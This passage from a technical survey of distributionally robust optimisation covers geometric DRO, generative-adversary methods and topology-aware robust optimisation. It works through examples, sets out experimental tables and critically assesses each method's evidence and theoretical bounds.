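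The method first links each training input to its $k$ nearest neighbours, which gives a graph that roughly follows the manifold. Every example starts with the same probability weight, which then flows along the edges towards examples with higher losses. After a fixed time $T$, the flow stops and a gradient step updates the model on the reweighted data. This changes the losses, so the flow starts again from equal weights.

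If $p_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss, the flow follows

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_{j\sim i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j) \;+\; \beta\sum_{j\sim i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ln p_j-\ln p_i),$$

where the sums run over the neighbours of $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of an edge. The factor $\kappa_{ij}$ is the current weight of the example that probability is leaving, so no weight can become negative. The second term, with a small $\beta$, pushes the weights back towards equality.

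In a simple case, three examples form a chain, A–B–C, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. Each edge has weight 1, and the time step is 0.1. Each example starts with weight 1/3, so the second term is zero in the first step. The flow from A to B is $0.1 \times \tfrac13 \times 0.3 = 0.01$, and the flow from B to C is $0.1 \times \tfrac13 \times 1.5 = 0.05$. The new weights of A, B and C are 0.323, 0.293 and 0.383.

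B now has less weight than A, despite its higher loss, because it passes weight on faster than it receives it. If we ignore the second term, the weights of A, B and C after ten steps are 0.25, 0.11 and 0.64. C would have stayed at 1/3 whatever its loss if there were no edge between B and C, and an extra edge between A and C would have raised it to 0.44 after a single step.

The graph limits the influence of a wrong label because, in a short time, a mislabelled example can draw weight only from the few examples around it. In a Kullback-Leibler ball, it can draw weight from the whole dataset. A large region of high loss receives weight along its whole border. The same limit means that a minority group with no edges to the rest of the data can never increase its total share of the weight, however badly the model performs on it. A method that appeared the following year builds its graph from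 whole groups instead of single examples.

The method sets a stopping time $T$ instead of a radius. The radius limits the "geometric Wasserstein distance", which is the least effort needed to turn one set of weights into another by moving probability along the edges. This distance has no simple formula, so Liu and colleagues run the flow and accept whatever radius it reaches. A designer therefore can't fix the radius in advance, and it changes with the model during training. Liu and colleagues prove that the weights approach the worst case for the radius reached exponentially fast as $T$ grows.

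If the graph links every pair of examples and the radius is unlimited, geometric DRO becomes Kullback-Leibler DRO. The flow stops when its two terms balance along every edge, which happens when

$$p_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\beta}.$$

These are the exponential weights of the Kullback-Leibler ball, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. The same balance holds on any connected graph, so the graph affects the result only because the flow stops early. In the chain with $\beta = 0.5$, running the flow long enough would give C 93% of the weight.

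### Results for geometric DRO

In the main simulation, the outcome depends on five stable features. A sixth feature, $V$, roughly equals the outcome in 95% of the 10,000 training examples and its negative in the other 5%. Four more features are noise. A parameter $r$ controls how $V$ relates to the outcome. A negative $r$ reverses the sign, and a larger magnitude makes the relation more exact. The 5% minority in training has $r = -1.3$, and the test data go as far as $r = -3.0$. All the models are linear. The table shows the root-mean-square error. Its last column is for a version of the simulation where 20 training examples have wrong labels.

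| Method | Training majority | Training minority | Test, $r=-3.0$ | Test, 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.339 | 0.877 | 0.890 | 0.877 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.845 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.861 |
| Geometric DRO | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.550 |

Wasserstein DRO did no better than ordinary training. Geometric DRO had almost the same error on the majority, the minority and the test data, because it learned to rely very little on $V$. When 20 out of 10,000 labels were wrong, the two f-divergence methods lost most of their benefit, but the error of geometric DRO rose by only about a tenth.

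This protection made the error on the majority 45% higher than with ordinary training. With the same mix of groups, ordinary training would still have the lower overall error, 0.38 against 0.49. On these figures, geometric DRO becomes the better choice once the minority grows from 5% to about 20% of the data.

The graph also has to separate the two groups. The results above use 5 neighbours, and with 20 the test error was about the same, at 0.508. With 100 neighbours, many edges crossed between the groups and the error rose to 0.683, close to the 0.724 of Kullback-Leibler DRO. Using fewer neighbours makes training converge more slowly, because weight takes longer to spread through a sparse graph.

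A second simulation hid ten informative dimensions inside 300. An irrelevant attribute matched the label in 85% of the training examples and in none of the test examples. Test accuracy was 15% for ordinary training, 64% for chi-square DRO and 77% for geometric DRO. Flipping 4% of the training labels lowered accuracy to 55% for chi-square DRO and 70% for geometric DRO.

Liu and colleagues also used a version of the coloured-digit task with 5,000 training images. Colour was paired with the label one way in 85% of the training images, and the pairing was reversed in every test image. Test accuracy was 11.6% for ordinary training, 28.7% for Kullback-Leibler DRO, 42.0% for chi-square DRO and 69.6% for geometric DRO. Geometric DRO scored 71.7% on the training data, so it lost only 2.1 percentage points when the colours were reversed.

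Part of that advantage may come from how closely the networks fitted the data. Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein DRO both reached 100% training accuracy, and once a network fits every example, reweighting the examples changes little. A comparison at equal training accuracy would show more clearly how much the graph contributes.

In a dataset of real radar signals, one class was harder to classify than the other. Geometric DRO raised accuracy on the hard class from 48% to 74%, compared with 63% for Kullback-Leibler DRO. Accuracy on the easy class also rose slightly, so robust training had no visible downside here, although the dataset is small.

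The evidence is promising but narrow. The largest gains come from small or synthetic datasets, and in the main simulation the test data lie on the same surface as the training data by design. In the digit task, images with the reversed colour relation make up 15% of the training set, so the test distribution is roughly a reweighting of the training data, at a chi-square distance of 5.7. Chi-square DRO could in principle cover that shift too, but a ball large enough to do so would also contain many unwanted distributions.

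Like an f-divergence ball, the set in geometric DRO contains no new points. Liu and colleagues say the method does not address test data that fall entirely off the training manifold, a problem they regard as intractable without more information or stronger assumptions. A follow-up, *Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), identifies excessive focus on noisy samples as a probable root cause of pessimism and uses data geometry to reduce their influence.

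### Adversaries that generate data

A generative model can produce examples that are not in the training set but look as if they could be. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use such a model as the adversary. In their main version it is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by reversing a process that adds noise in small steps. Its reconstruction loss $J$ measures how well it can predict the noise added to real training examples. If $\phi$ denotes the generator's parameters, the adversary solves

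$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\phi}[\ell(\theta;z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\phi,P)\le\epsilon.$$

The method, called GAS-DRO, starts with a generator trained on the real data. It draws samples from the generator, measures the predictor's loss on them, and adjusts the generator to make high-loss samples more common. A penalty on the reconstruction loss rises whenever that loss exceeds the budget $\epsilon$. The predictor then trains on samples from the adjusted generator, and the cycle repeats.

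Wen and Yang prove that the reconstruction loss, plus terms that do not depend on $\phi$, is an upper bound on the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)$. The training distribution $P$ is the first argument, as in the ball that Van Parys and colleagues recommend, so the adversary can give probability to unseen examples.

However, the relative entropy doesn't measure how realistic the new examples are. Suppose a generator reproduces the training distribution 90% of the time and outputs nonsense otherwise. Its relative entropy is only $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, whatever the nonsense looks like. Whether the other 10% is plausible depends on what the generator has learned and how far the adversary can alter it. In the experiments, the adversary adjusted only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 steps.

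These experiments concerned the carbon intensity of electricity, or emissions per unit of power. Wen and Yang trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, then tested on 14 datasets from earlier years or from Texas, Queensland and Britain. The table shows the mean squared error averaged over the 14 test datasets and on the one with the highest error.

| Method | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
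| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with added generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Generative adversary within a Kullback-Leibler ball | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein ball in a generator's internal space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on all 14 datasets. But adding generated data without an adversary achieved 62% of GAS-DRO's average improvement over ordinary training and slightly outperformed Kullback-Leibler DRO. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more varied data when there are only 438 real sequences. All 14 datasets are also shifted, so the results do not show how much the adversary increases error when conditions stay the same.

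### Robust decisions from a fixed generator

Some decisions depend on a generative model's predictions. A robot, for example, may choose its route based on how the model predicts pedestrians will move. The developer may be able to draw samples from the model but not retrain it or inspect its probabilities. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) build an uncertainty set for this case in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

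They leave the original generator unchanged and train a second one as the adversary. Let $P(\cdot\,|\,x)$ be the original model's distribution of outcomes in the current situation $x$, and $Q_\psi(\cdot\,|\,x)$ the second model's. The decision $w$ solves

$$\min_w\; \max_{\psi:\; S(Q_\psi(\cdot|x),\,P(\cdot|x))\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q_\psi(\cdot|x)}[\text{cost}(w,Y)].$$

The distance $S$ is a Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance that one can estimate from samples alone. A generator of the chosen type must be able to produce every member of the set, and each member's outcomes must lie close to the original forecast for this particular situation. A low average reconstruction loss over the training data would not ensure this closeness, because the average could be low even if the forecast for one unusual day had changed completely.

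The radius also has a direct meaning for the decision. If moving an outcome by one unit changes the cost by at most $L$, then for $M$ samples and a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$, the adversary can change the average cost by at most

$$L\sqrt{\rho+\varepsilon\ln M}.$$

When the smoothing term is negligible, a radius of 0.04 limits the change to $0.2L$.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of decision. The first is a newsvendor problem, which is to choose how much of several products to order given recent conditions. They used synthetic data, in which rare conditions sometimes bring unusual demand that the original generator underestimates, and real retail sales of 20 products. The second is how to steer a robot past pedestrians, tested in 200 cases, using a pretrained model called SocialGAN to predict the pedestrians' movements. The regret in the table is the extra cost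 compared with ordering when the true demand distribution is known.

| Method | Regret, rare conditions | Retail cost | Average retail order | Collisions | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator alone | 22.6 | 1,230 | 64.6 | 22 | 200 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 26.6 | 1,459 | 71.3 | 14 | 200 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 18.4 | 1,213 | 66.4 | 34 | 142 |
| GAS-DRO | 15.9 | 1,712 | 86.4 | – | – |
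| Generative DRO | 9.0 | 1,203 | 67.1 | 11 | 195 |

In the robot task, Wasserstein DRO kept the robot further from pedestrians on average than any other method, but it also caused the most collisions, and the robot failed to reach its goal in 58 cases. Its adversary moves the predicted paths directly, so they need not resemble the way people walk. The robot then takes long detours to avoid unlikely movements and can run into people on the way.

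Generative DRO halved the number of collisions compared with the original forecasts. It had only three fewer collisions than Kullback-Leibler DRO, which could easily be chance, especially as the 200 cases came from just 50 scenes. The difference in near misses was clearer, at 55 against 90. The researchers chose cases where a straight path looked risky, so the results do not show how much the method would change an ordinary journey.

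On the retail data, the method cut costs by 2.2% compared with the original generator and by 0.8% compared with Wasserstein DRO. The 60% reduction in regret came from the synthetic task, which the researchers built around the kind of error the method is meant to correct.

### When the generator is wrong

If the generator cannot produce the outcomes that matter, the worst case it finds will be too mild. Wen and Yang call a generator $\Gamma$-expressive if it can come within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of every possible test distribution. If the predictor's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the generator's limits can widen the gap between the worst case it finds and the real one by up to $L\Gamma$. With $L = 2$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$, that is 0.2. This result also requires a budget large enough to include the nearby distributions. Measuring $\Gamma$ requires knowing which test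 distributions are possible.

Generative DRO allows for some error in the original model, since its adversary can make underestimated outcomes more common. But its theorem measures the change in loss from the original forecast, so it gives no guarantee if the true distribution lies outside the set. Suppose a pedestrian model has never learned that people sometimes turn back. An adversary of the same type may need a larger radius to generate this movement, or may be unable to generate it at all. Zhang and colleagues let the designer choose a different type of generator for the adversary, but the designer must know what kind of behaviour is missing.

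A generator can also have too much freedom. In the retail test, GAS-DRO led to orders a third larger than those from the original generator and had the highest cost of any method, 39% above the cost of using the original forecasts. Stock ran out in 1.9% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the original generator, but the cost of unsold goods outweighed this benefit. The comparison comes from researchers proposing a rival method, and a different budget might have led to smaller orders. On the synthetic task, GAS-DRO had the second-lowest regret.

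## Using the topology of the training distributions, from 2023

Geometric DRO lets probability flow along a graph of neighbouring examples. In topology-aware robust optimisation (TRO), Qiao and Peng use a graph of neighbouring groups, and "topology" means little more than which groups are neighbours. They object that group DRO gives most of the weight to the group with the highest loss, even if that group is an outlier with little relevance to future data. TRO keeps the adversary's weights close to a prior that favours groups in the middle of the graph, which Qiao and Peng call influential. Their earlier paper, *Graph-Relational Distributionally Robust Optimization*, had the same aim and also covered partly known graphs.

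### Drawing the graph

Each group is a node in a graph. If the designer already knows which groups are adjacent, they connect those groups with edges. For example, with weather records from American states, an edge connects any two states that share a border.

Otherwise, TRO measures the distance between groups from the data, using the earth mover's distance, which is the Wasserstein distance calculated with unsquared distances. Calculating it exactly is slow for many groups, so Qiao and Peng use a faster approximation from *Diffusion Earth Mover's Distance and Distribution Embeddings* (Tong, Huguet and colleagues, 2021). Tong and colleagues used it to compare 210 samples from COVID-19 patients, each a large set of measured cells.

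The calculation starts with an ordinarily trained model, whose internal features $f(x)$ represent every example from every group. The affinity of two examples is

$$K_{ij} = e^{-\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|^2/\sigma^2},$$

which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. Two rescalings turn these affinities into a diffusion operator $P$:

$$M = Q^{-1}KQ^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}M,$$

where $Q$ and $D$ are diagonal matrices that hold the row sums of $K$ and $M$. The first rescaling corrects for regions where examples are crowded together. After the second, every row of $P$ sums to 1, so $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a random walker at example $i$ steps to example $j$.

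Each group then spreads over the graph. If $\mathbf{1}_e$ has a 1 for each of the $n_e$ examples in group $e$ and a 0 for all others, the group's density after $t$ steps is

$$\mu_e^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n_e}\,P^t\,\mathbf{1}_e.$$

A few steps preserve fine detail, while many steps leave only a blurred outline. The distance between two groups adds up their differences at the scales $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^J$:

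$$W(e,e') = \big\|\mu_e^{(2^J)}-\mu_{e'}^{(2^J)}\big\|_1 + \sum_{k=0}^{J-1} 2^{-(J-k-1)\alpha}\,\big\|\Delta_e^k-\Delta_{e'}^k\big\|_1,$$

where $\Delta_e^k = \mu_e^{(2^{k+1})}-\mu_e^{(2^k)}$ is the change from one scale to the next. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1/2, sets how much the finer scales count.

Suppose three groups have one example each, with features at 0, 1 and 2, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Before diffusion, every pair of groups is at distance 2 because no two groups share an example. After one step, neighbouring groups are at distance 1.03 and the outer two are at 1.50, so the distance begins to reflect how far apart the groups' features are.

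Tong and colleagues prove that, with enough data from a smooth closed manifold, their distance is equivalent to an earth mover's distance along the manifold, with each length raised to the power $2\alpha$. "Equivalent" means that the ratio of the two distances stays between two fixed constants, so they can still rank pairs of groups differently. If the constants were 1 and 3, for example, two pairs of groups at true distances of 1 and 2 could receive values of 3 and 2. The theorem therefore doesn't ensure that the graph connects the groups that are really closest.

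The method also has to drop the longer edges from its graph of groups, but the published algorithm goes from distances to centralities without giving a cutoff. The diffusion distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if every pair of groups had an edge of the corresponding length, the direct edge would always be a shortest route and no group would need to lie between two others.

### From centrality to group weights

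TRO measures how central a group is by its betweenness, a quantity from the study of social networks. If $\sigma(s,t)$ is the number of shortest paths between groups $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma(s,t\,|\,e)$ is the number of those that pass through $e$, then

$$c_e = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma(s,t\,|\,e)}{\sigma(s,t)}, \qquad p_e = \frac{e^{c_e}}{\sum_h e^{c_h}}.$$

The second formula, called a softmax, turns the centralities into a prior $p$ whose entries sum to 1. The adversary can still choose any mixture of the training groups, but it now pays for moving away from the prior:

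$$\min_\theta \max_q \Big\{\sum_e q_e R_e(\theta) - \lambda\sum_e (q_e-p_e)^2\Big\}.$$

Training alternates between a gradient step that lowers the model's loss and a gradient step that improves the adversary's weights. A projection then ensures that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For convex losses, Qiao and Peng prove that training converges at the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate as group DRO.

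If none of the weights reaches zero, the adversary's best choice is

$$q_e = p_e + \frac{R_e - \bar R}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar R$ is the plain average of the group losses. A group therefore gets a large weight if it is central, if its loss is high, or both.

In a chain of three groups, A–B–C, the only shortest path that passes through another group is the one from A to C through B. The centralities are therefore 0, 1 and 0, and the prior is 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The losses in this example are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

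| $\lambda$ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

Group DRO would put all the weight on C. With $\lambda = 1$, C still gets twice its prior weight, but B gets slightly more. If C were the clinic with careless records, the other two clinics would still hold most of the weight. With a small $\lambda$ they lose that majority, and below about 0.22 the result here is the same as group DRO. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the units of the loss, because doubling every loss doubles how far the weights move.

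### The original experiments

Qiao and Peng compared TRO with ordinary training (ERM), group DRO and several other methods, and chose settings using only data from the training groups. The table gives their results for the version of TRO that learns its graph from data. The two temperature rows show mean squared error, where lower is better, and the flood row shows the overlap between predicted and true flooded areas divided by their combined area. The other rows show accuracy in percent.

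| Test | ERM | Group DRO | TRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-15 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 67.9 | 58.0 (ERM) |
| DG-60 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 90.7 | 86.9 (risk extrapolation) |
| Temperature, north to south | 1.426 | 1.356 | 1.129 | 1.194 (risk extrapolation) |
| Temperature, east to west | 1.716 | 1.684 | 1.458 | 1.616 (risk extrapolation) |
| Floods | 0.430 | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.433 (group DRO) |
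| PACS | 85.7 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 86.0 (CORAL) |
| Terra | 47.2 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 49.3 (MMD) |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 78.7 (DANN) |

DG-15 is a synthetic task with 15 groups of 100 examples each. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*. Each group has its own randomly chosen point in the plane. Half the group's examples scatter around that point and have one label, and the other half scatter around its mirror image across the origin and have the other label. Groups with points in similar directions therefore have similar boundaries between the classes. Qiao and Peng trained on six connected groups and tested on the other nine.

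Group DRO scored below 50%, worse than guessing, which is possible because a boundary that fits one group can get most of the labels wrong in another. If the groups' points lie one unit from the origin, a straight boundary that suits one group classifies 84% of its points correctly, but only 31% of the points in a group whose direction differs by 120 degrees. Group DRO gave its highest weight to the training group furthest from the test groups, which is the paper's clearest example of a misleading worst-case group.

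But the failure may depend heavily on the choice of groups. Yao and colleagues used five groups each for training, validation and testing, and found that group DRO was the strongest method that trains a single model. Group DRO also beat ordinary training on DG-60, where Qiao and Peng picked six of the 60 groups at random for training.

The temperature task uses monthly averages for 48 American states from 2008 to 2019. The model predicts six months of temperatures from the previous six. For the north-to-south test, Qiao and Peng trained on the 24 northern states and grouped the southern ones by how many borders separate them from the nearest training state. "Prior alone" in the table below is ordinary training with the groups fixed at their prior weights.

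| Southern states | ERM | Group DRO | Risk extrapolation | TRO | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away | 1.084 | 0.931 | 0.487 | 0.855 | 1.320 |
| Two steps | 1.265 | 1.170 | 0.944 | 0.950 | 1.604 |
| Further | 1.975 | 2.027 | 2.266 | 1.604 | 2.635 |
| All | 1.426 | 1.356 | 1.194 | 1.129 | 1.829 |

Over all southern states, TRO's error was 21% below that of ordinary training, while group DRO's was only 5% below. TRO also had lower error than risk extrapolation, which encourages equal losses across groups, but only because of the most distant states. For the nearest states, risk extrapolation had little more than half of TRO's error, so on these figures it would be the better choice for a forecaster who expects to move only slightly beyond the training region. In the east-to-west test, TRO had lower error than risk extrapolation at every distance.

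In the flood task, a model marks flooded areas in satellite images from 11 events. Qiao and Peng trained on ten of them and tested on the eleventh, a flood in Bolivia. On held-out images from the training events, ordinary training scored 0.489 and TRO 0.485, so TRO's caution barely lowered its score. Its two-point gain on new data comes from the Bolivian flood alone. In TRO's graph, the floods in India and Nigeria were the most central and those in Ghana and Cambodia the least. Qiao and Peng suggest, plausibly, that heavy rain, the most common cause of floods, caused the first pair and that something more unusual, such as a dam collapse, caused the second. They came up with this explanation after seeing the graph.

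The last three rows of the first table come from DomainBed, the common test for new image domains. TRO beat the best rival on PACS by half a point, fell just short of it on Terra, and did no better than group DRO on VLCS. The comparison is a little harsh on TRO, since the best rival is a different method on each dataset and nobody would have known in advance which to use. Averaged over the three datasets, TRO was 0.8 points ahead of ordinary training, which is about as large a gain as any method achieves on DomainBed.

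All of TRO's results come from three runs with different random seeds, and the tables for the synthetic, temperature and flood tasks don't report how much the results varied between runs. A gap of 0.017 on floods might be due to chance, though the gaps of ten points or more on the synthetic data are very unlikely to be.

### How much the graph contributes

The prior on its own made the temperature forecasts 28% worse than ordinary training. Qiao and Peng conclude that the gain comes from combining central groups with worst-case groups. Another reading is that the prior misdirects training and the adversary corrects it. TRO picked out New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts as central, but their weather is a poor guide to that of Texas or Florida, and the prior alone did worst in the most distant states.

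TRO could still beat group DRO with an unhelpful prior, because any penalty on moving the weights away from the prior stops all the weight from going to one group. A run with the same penalty but equal prior weights would show how much of the gain comes from the graph rather than the penalty, but the paper doesn't include one. The closest result is on VLCS, where Qiao and Peng suspect that all groups have the same centrality, which would make the prior uniform. TRO and group DRO had the same average accuracy on that dataset. This is weak evidence that the graph helps, because the groups in VLCS differ little and neither method had much to gain.

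The penalty may also have had little effect in some tests. On the flood data, the best $\lambda$ was 0.01. At that value, the adversary's best response puts all the weight on the worst group once its loss exceeds every other group's by 0.04, whatever the prior, though in practice the weights move in small steps and may not get that far. Qiao and Peng report that the flood validation score stayed stable over a wide range of $\lambda$, which they count as a strength, but it also means that validation data from the training events was little help in deciding how far to trust the graph.

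The version of TRO that uses known borders has an advantage over the other methods because it uses the test groups' positions in the graph, which the designer must know. Its centralities count only paths from training groups to test groups. Suppose a single test group is attached to C in the chain A–B–C. All paths to it from A and B then run through C, so the centralities of A, B and C become 0, 1 and 2, and the prior changes to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The data-driven version counts only paths between training groups, so it would keep the prior that favours B.

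Knowing the test groups' positions in the graph doesn't explain TRO's success, since the data-driven version did slightly better in all four comparisons. On north to south, for example, its error was 1.129, against 1.177 for the version based on borders. Perhaps borders are a crude guide to similar weather. But if a group's position in the graph matters, it is odd that knowing the test groups' positions brought no visible benefit.

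### What the bound says

Qiao and Peng also give a bound on the risk under a test distribution $P$. Let $\Lambda$ be the set of group weights that the adversary may choose, $B$ the largest possible loss and $m$ the number of groups. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(\theta) \;\le\; \hat R_\Lambda(\theta) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}(\Lambda) + B\,\mathcal{D}(P\,\|\,P_\Lambda) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Lambda|/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

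The first term is the weighted training loss. The second measures how easily the model class could fit random noise. The third grows with the distance from the test distribution to the mixtures in the set. Qiao and Peng prove their two convergence theorems but state this bound without proof.

The paper argues that the topological prior makes the bound tight by reducing the distance term, as long as the test distribution is a mixture of the training groups. But group DRO allows every such mixture, so its distance term is already zero in that case. If the term means the distance to the nearest allowed mixture, narrowing the set of allowed mixtures can't reduce it and may increase it. A smaller set does lower the worst weighted loss and the term for fitting noise.

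In the chain, when the weights are restricted to those no further from the prior than the adversary's choice at $\lambda = 1$, the worst weighted loss is 0.55, compared with 0.90 for group DRO. If the test data follow the prior, the actual loss is 0.41, so TRO's guarantee is much closer to it than group DRO's.

If all the test data come from C, the actual loss is 0.90, not 0.55. No allowed mixture contains more than 43% of C, so if the groups don't overlap, the nearest one is at a total variation distance of 0.57 from the test distribution. Adding this distance to 0.55 gives a bound of 1.12, which is uninformative because the maximum loss is 1. Group DRO's guarantee of 0.90 would equal the actual loss. The prior therefore improves the guarantee only if the test mixture is close to it.

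As printed, the last term shrinks with the number of groups, not the number of examples. With the six training groups of DG-15 and 95% confidence, it is therefore at least half the maximum loss, however much data each group contains. The term also depends on the number of members of $\Lambda$, which is infinite for a continuous range of weights. A corrected statement would presumably use the total number of examples and a finite grid of weights.

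### When a central group is a good guide

A central group should be useful if new groups tend to fall between the old ones and if neighbouring groups have similar relations between input and label. Yao and colleagues write the second condition as

$$\|h^{(i)}-h^{(j)}\|_\infty \le G\,\|Z^{(i)}-Z^{(j)}\|,$$

where $h^{(i)}$ is the predictor for group $i$, $Z^{(i)}$ describes the group (by its location, say) and $G$ is a constant. PACS may be a case where both conditions hold. With cartoons as the test group, the other three form a chain with art in the middle, between photographs and sketches. Qiao and Peng suggest that art combines photographic detail with many styles, which would make it a fair guide to cartoons. TRO reached 82.1% on cartoons, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training and 79.9% for group DRO.

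However, if the test groups lie beyond one end of the graph, the training groups at that end are probably the most useful, and data-driven centrality gives them the least weight. Moving from northern to southern states is a shift of this kind, which is consistent with the poor results from using the prior alone.

Betweenness is also high for groups that connect others, even if they aren't typical. For example, suppose two tight clusters of five hospitals are joined only by an eleventh hospital, which has an edge to each of the ten. All 25 shortest paths between the clusters run through it, so its centrality is 25, and every other hospital's is 0. The softmax then gives it more than 99.99% of the prior, although future hospitals would more likely resemble one of the clusters. Dividing betweenness by the number of pairs of other hospitals, 45, is a common normalisation and would reduce its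 share to 15%. TRO's formula does not include this step, so the strength of the prior can depend on whether the software normalises betweenness.

Finally, the learned graph may miss a conditional shift, because it is based only on input features. Two towns whose borrowers have the same incomes would look identical in the graph even if high rents made borrowers in one town much less likely to repay.

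### Later tests and successors

Yao and colleagues ran TRO as one of many baselines for their own method, D³G. This is the closest thing to an independent replication. They gave every method an extra input describing each group, such as its location, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. The land-use rows show accuracy in the worst region, and the protein rows show a ranking score (the area under the ROC curve) for predicting whether a molecule binds to a new protein.

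| Task | ERM | Group DRO | TRO | D³G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, north to south (error) | 0.445 | 0.413 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Temperature, east to west (error) | 0.328 | 0.434 | 0.281 | 0.236 |
| Land use, Asia (%) | 26.1 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 28.1 |
| Land use, worldwide (%) | 34.9 | 31.2 | 37.5 | 39.5 |
| Protein binding, first subset (%) | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Protein binding, second subset (%) | 71.9 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 77.2 |

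TRO beat ordinary training and group DRO on all six tasks. On the north-to-south task, it cut the error by 17%, close to the 21% in the original paper. Several gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but the worldwide land-use result is clear, and group DRO did worse than ordinary training there. The paper's text lists TRO among methods that do worse than a single universal model, but its table shows TRO beating ordinary training, which is one such model. Some other universal methods did beat TRO on particular tasks.

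D³G uses relations between groups differently. It trains a separate output layer for each training group and, for a new group $t$, averages their predictions according to how closely each group $d$ is related to $t$:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}.$$

A forecast for Texas would thus rely mostly on models for nearby states, regardless of their position in the overall graph. This method has no adversary, but the designer must know something about each new group in advance and use a different combination of models for each one, whereas the data-driven version of TRO produces one model for all of them.

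In the same paper, Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary model on training groups weighted by their closeness to the test group. This improved on ordinary training by 1.0 to 2.4 points in all four land-use and protein tasks, so fixed weights based on closeness helped even without an adversary. Fixed weights based on centrality had made results worse in the temperature task. Although the tasks differ, this suggests that centrality is a weak substitute for knowing where the test group lies.

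Relations learned entirely from data may be unreliable too. On the Asian land-use task, D³G reached 26.9% with no relations, 27.4% with geographical ones and only 21.2% with relations a network learned from the group descriptions. Combining the geographical and learned relations gave the best result. The learned relations tied Turkey less closely to Syria and Saudi Arabia than geography alone did, which Yao and colleagues attribute to a European influence on Turkish buildings.

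The most direct successor to TRO, from the same laboratory, is *Beyond the Federation* (Ma, Li and Peng, 2024). It applies the centrality prior to federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. The server can't compare examples from different hospitals, so it compares the hospitals' models and links those with similar parameters. It then applies a softmax to the models' betweenness centrality to get the prior, as in TRO.

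They trained a model to predict patient deaths on data from 58 American hospitals and tested it on 14 hospitals in the West. The area under the ROC curve was 57.2% for both ordinary federated averaging and a federated version of group DRO, and 58.4% with the centrality prior. For outlining brain tumours at new institutions, the overlap score was 71.5% for averaging, 72.1% for group DRO and 74.3% with the prior. Ordinary training on pooled data reached 67.0% and 83.1% on the two tasks, so the prior recovered only a small part of the performance lost by keeping the hospitals' data separate.

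Caution seems to have done little harm here. On the temperature task, the centrality prior gave slightly lower error in the training states than federated group DRO. The cutoff for edges affected accuracy, which ranged from 57.7% to 59.1% in one PACS test as the cutoff changed, compared with 55.8% for ordinary averaging.

Ma and colleagues note that the most central hospitals were in the Midwest and South, with none in the Northeast, and find this reasonable because the Midwest and South are closer to the West. But the graph contained no western hospitals, so closeness to the West can't explain why those hospitals were central.

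A University of Delaware dissertation, *Topology-informed robust optimization for out-of-distribution generalization*, extends the approach to systems that combine several expert models. Its method learns a graph of the models and uses the graph to choose models that complement each other.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses a related method without a graph. It trains classifiers for CT scans with group DRO and penalises weights that move away from a uniform prior, using relative entropy where TRO uses squared distance. As in TRO, the penalty is meant to stop one hard group from taking all the weight. The groups are four scanning centres in one task and eight combinations of gender and diagnosis in another. TRO's own experiments left out this kind of penalty, and as of October 2026 there seems to be no published comparison of uniform and centrality-based priors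 on the same data.

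## Replacing the strict worst case with a softer criterion

A penalty such as TRO's restrains the adversary, but the model is still judged by its loss on the distribution the adversary picks. Some proposals instead compare the model with the best one available for each distribution, and others let it fail on a small share of distributions.

### Regret instead of loss

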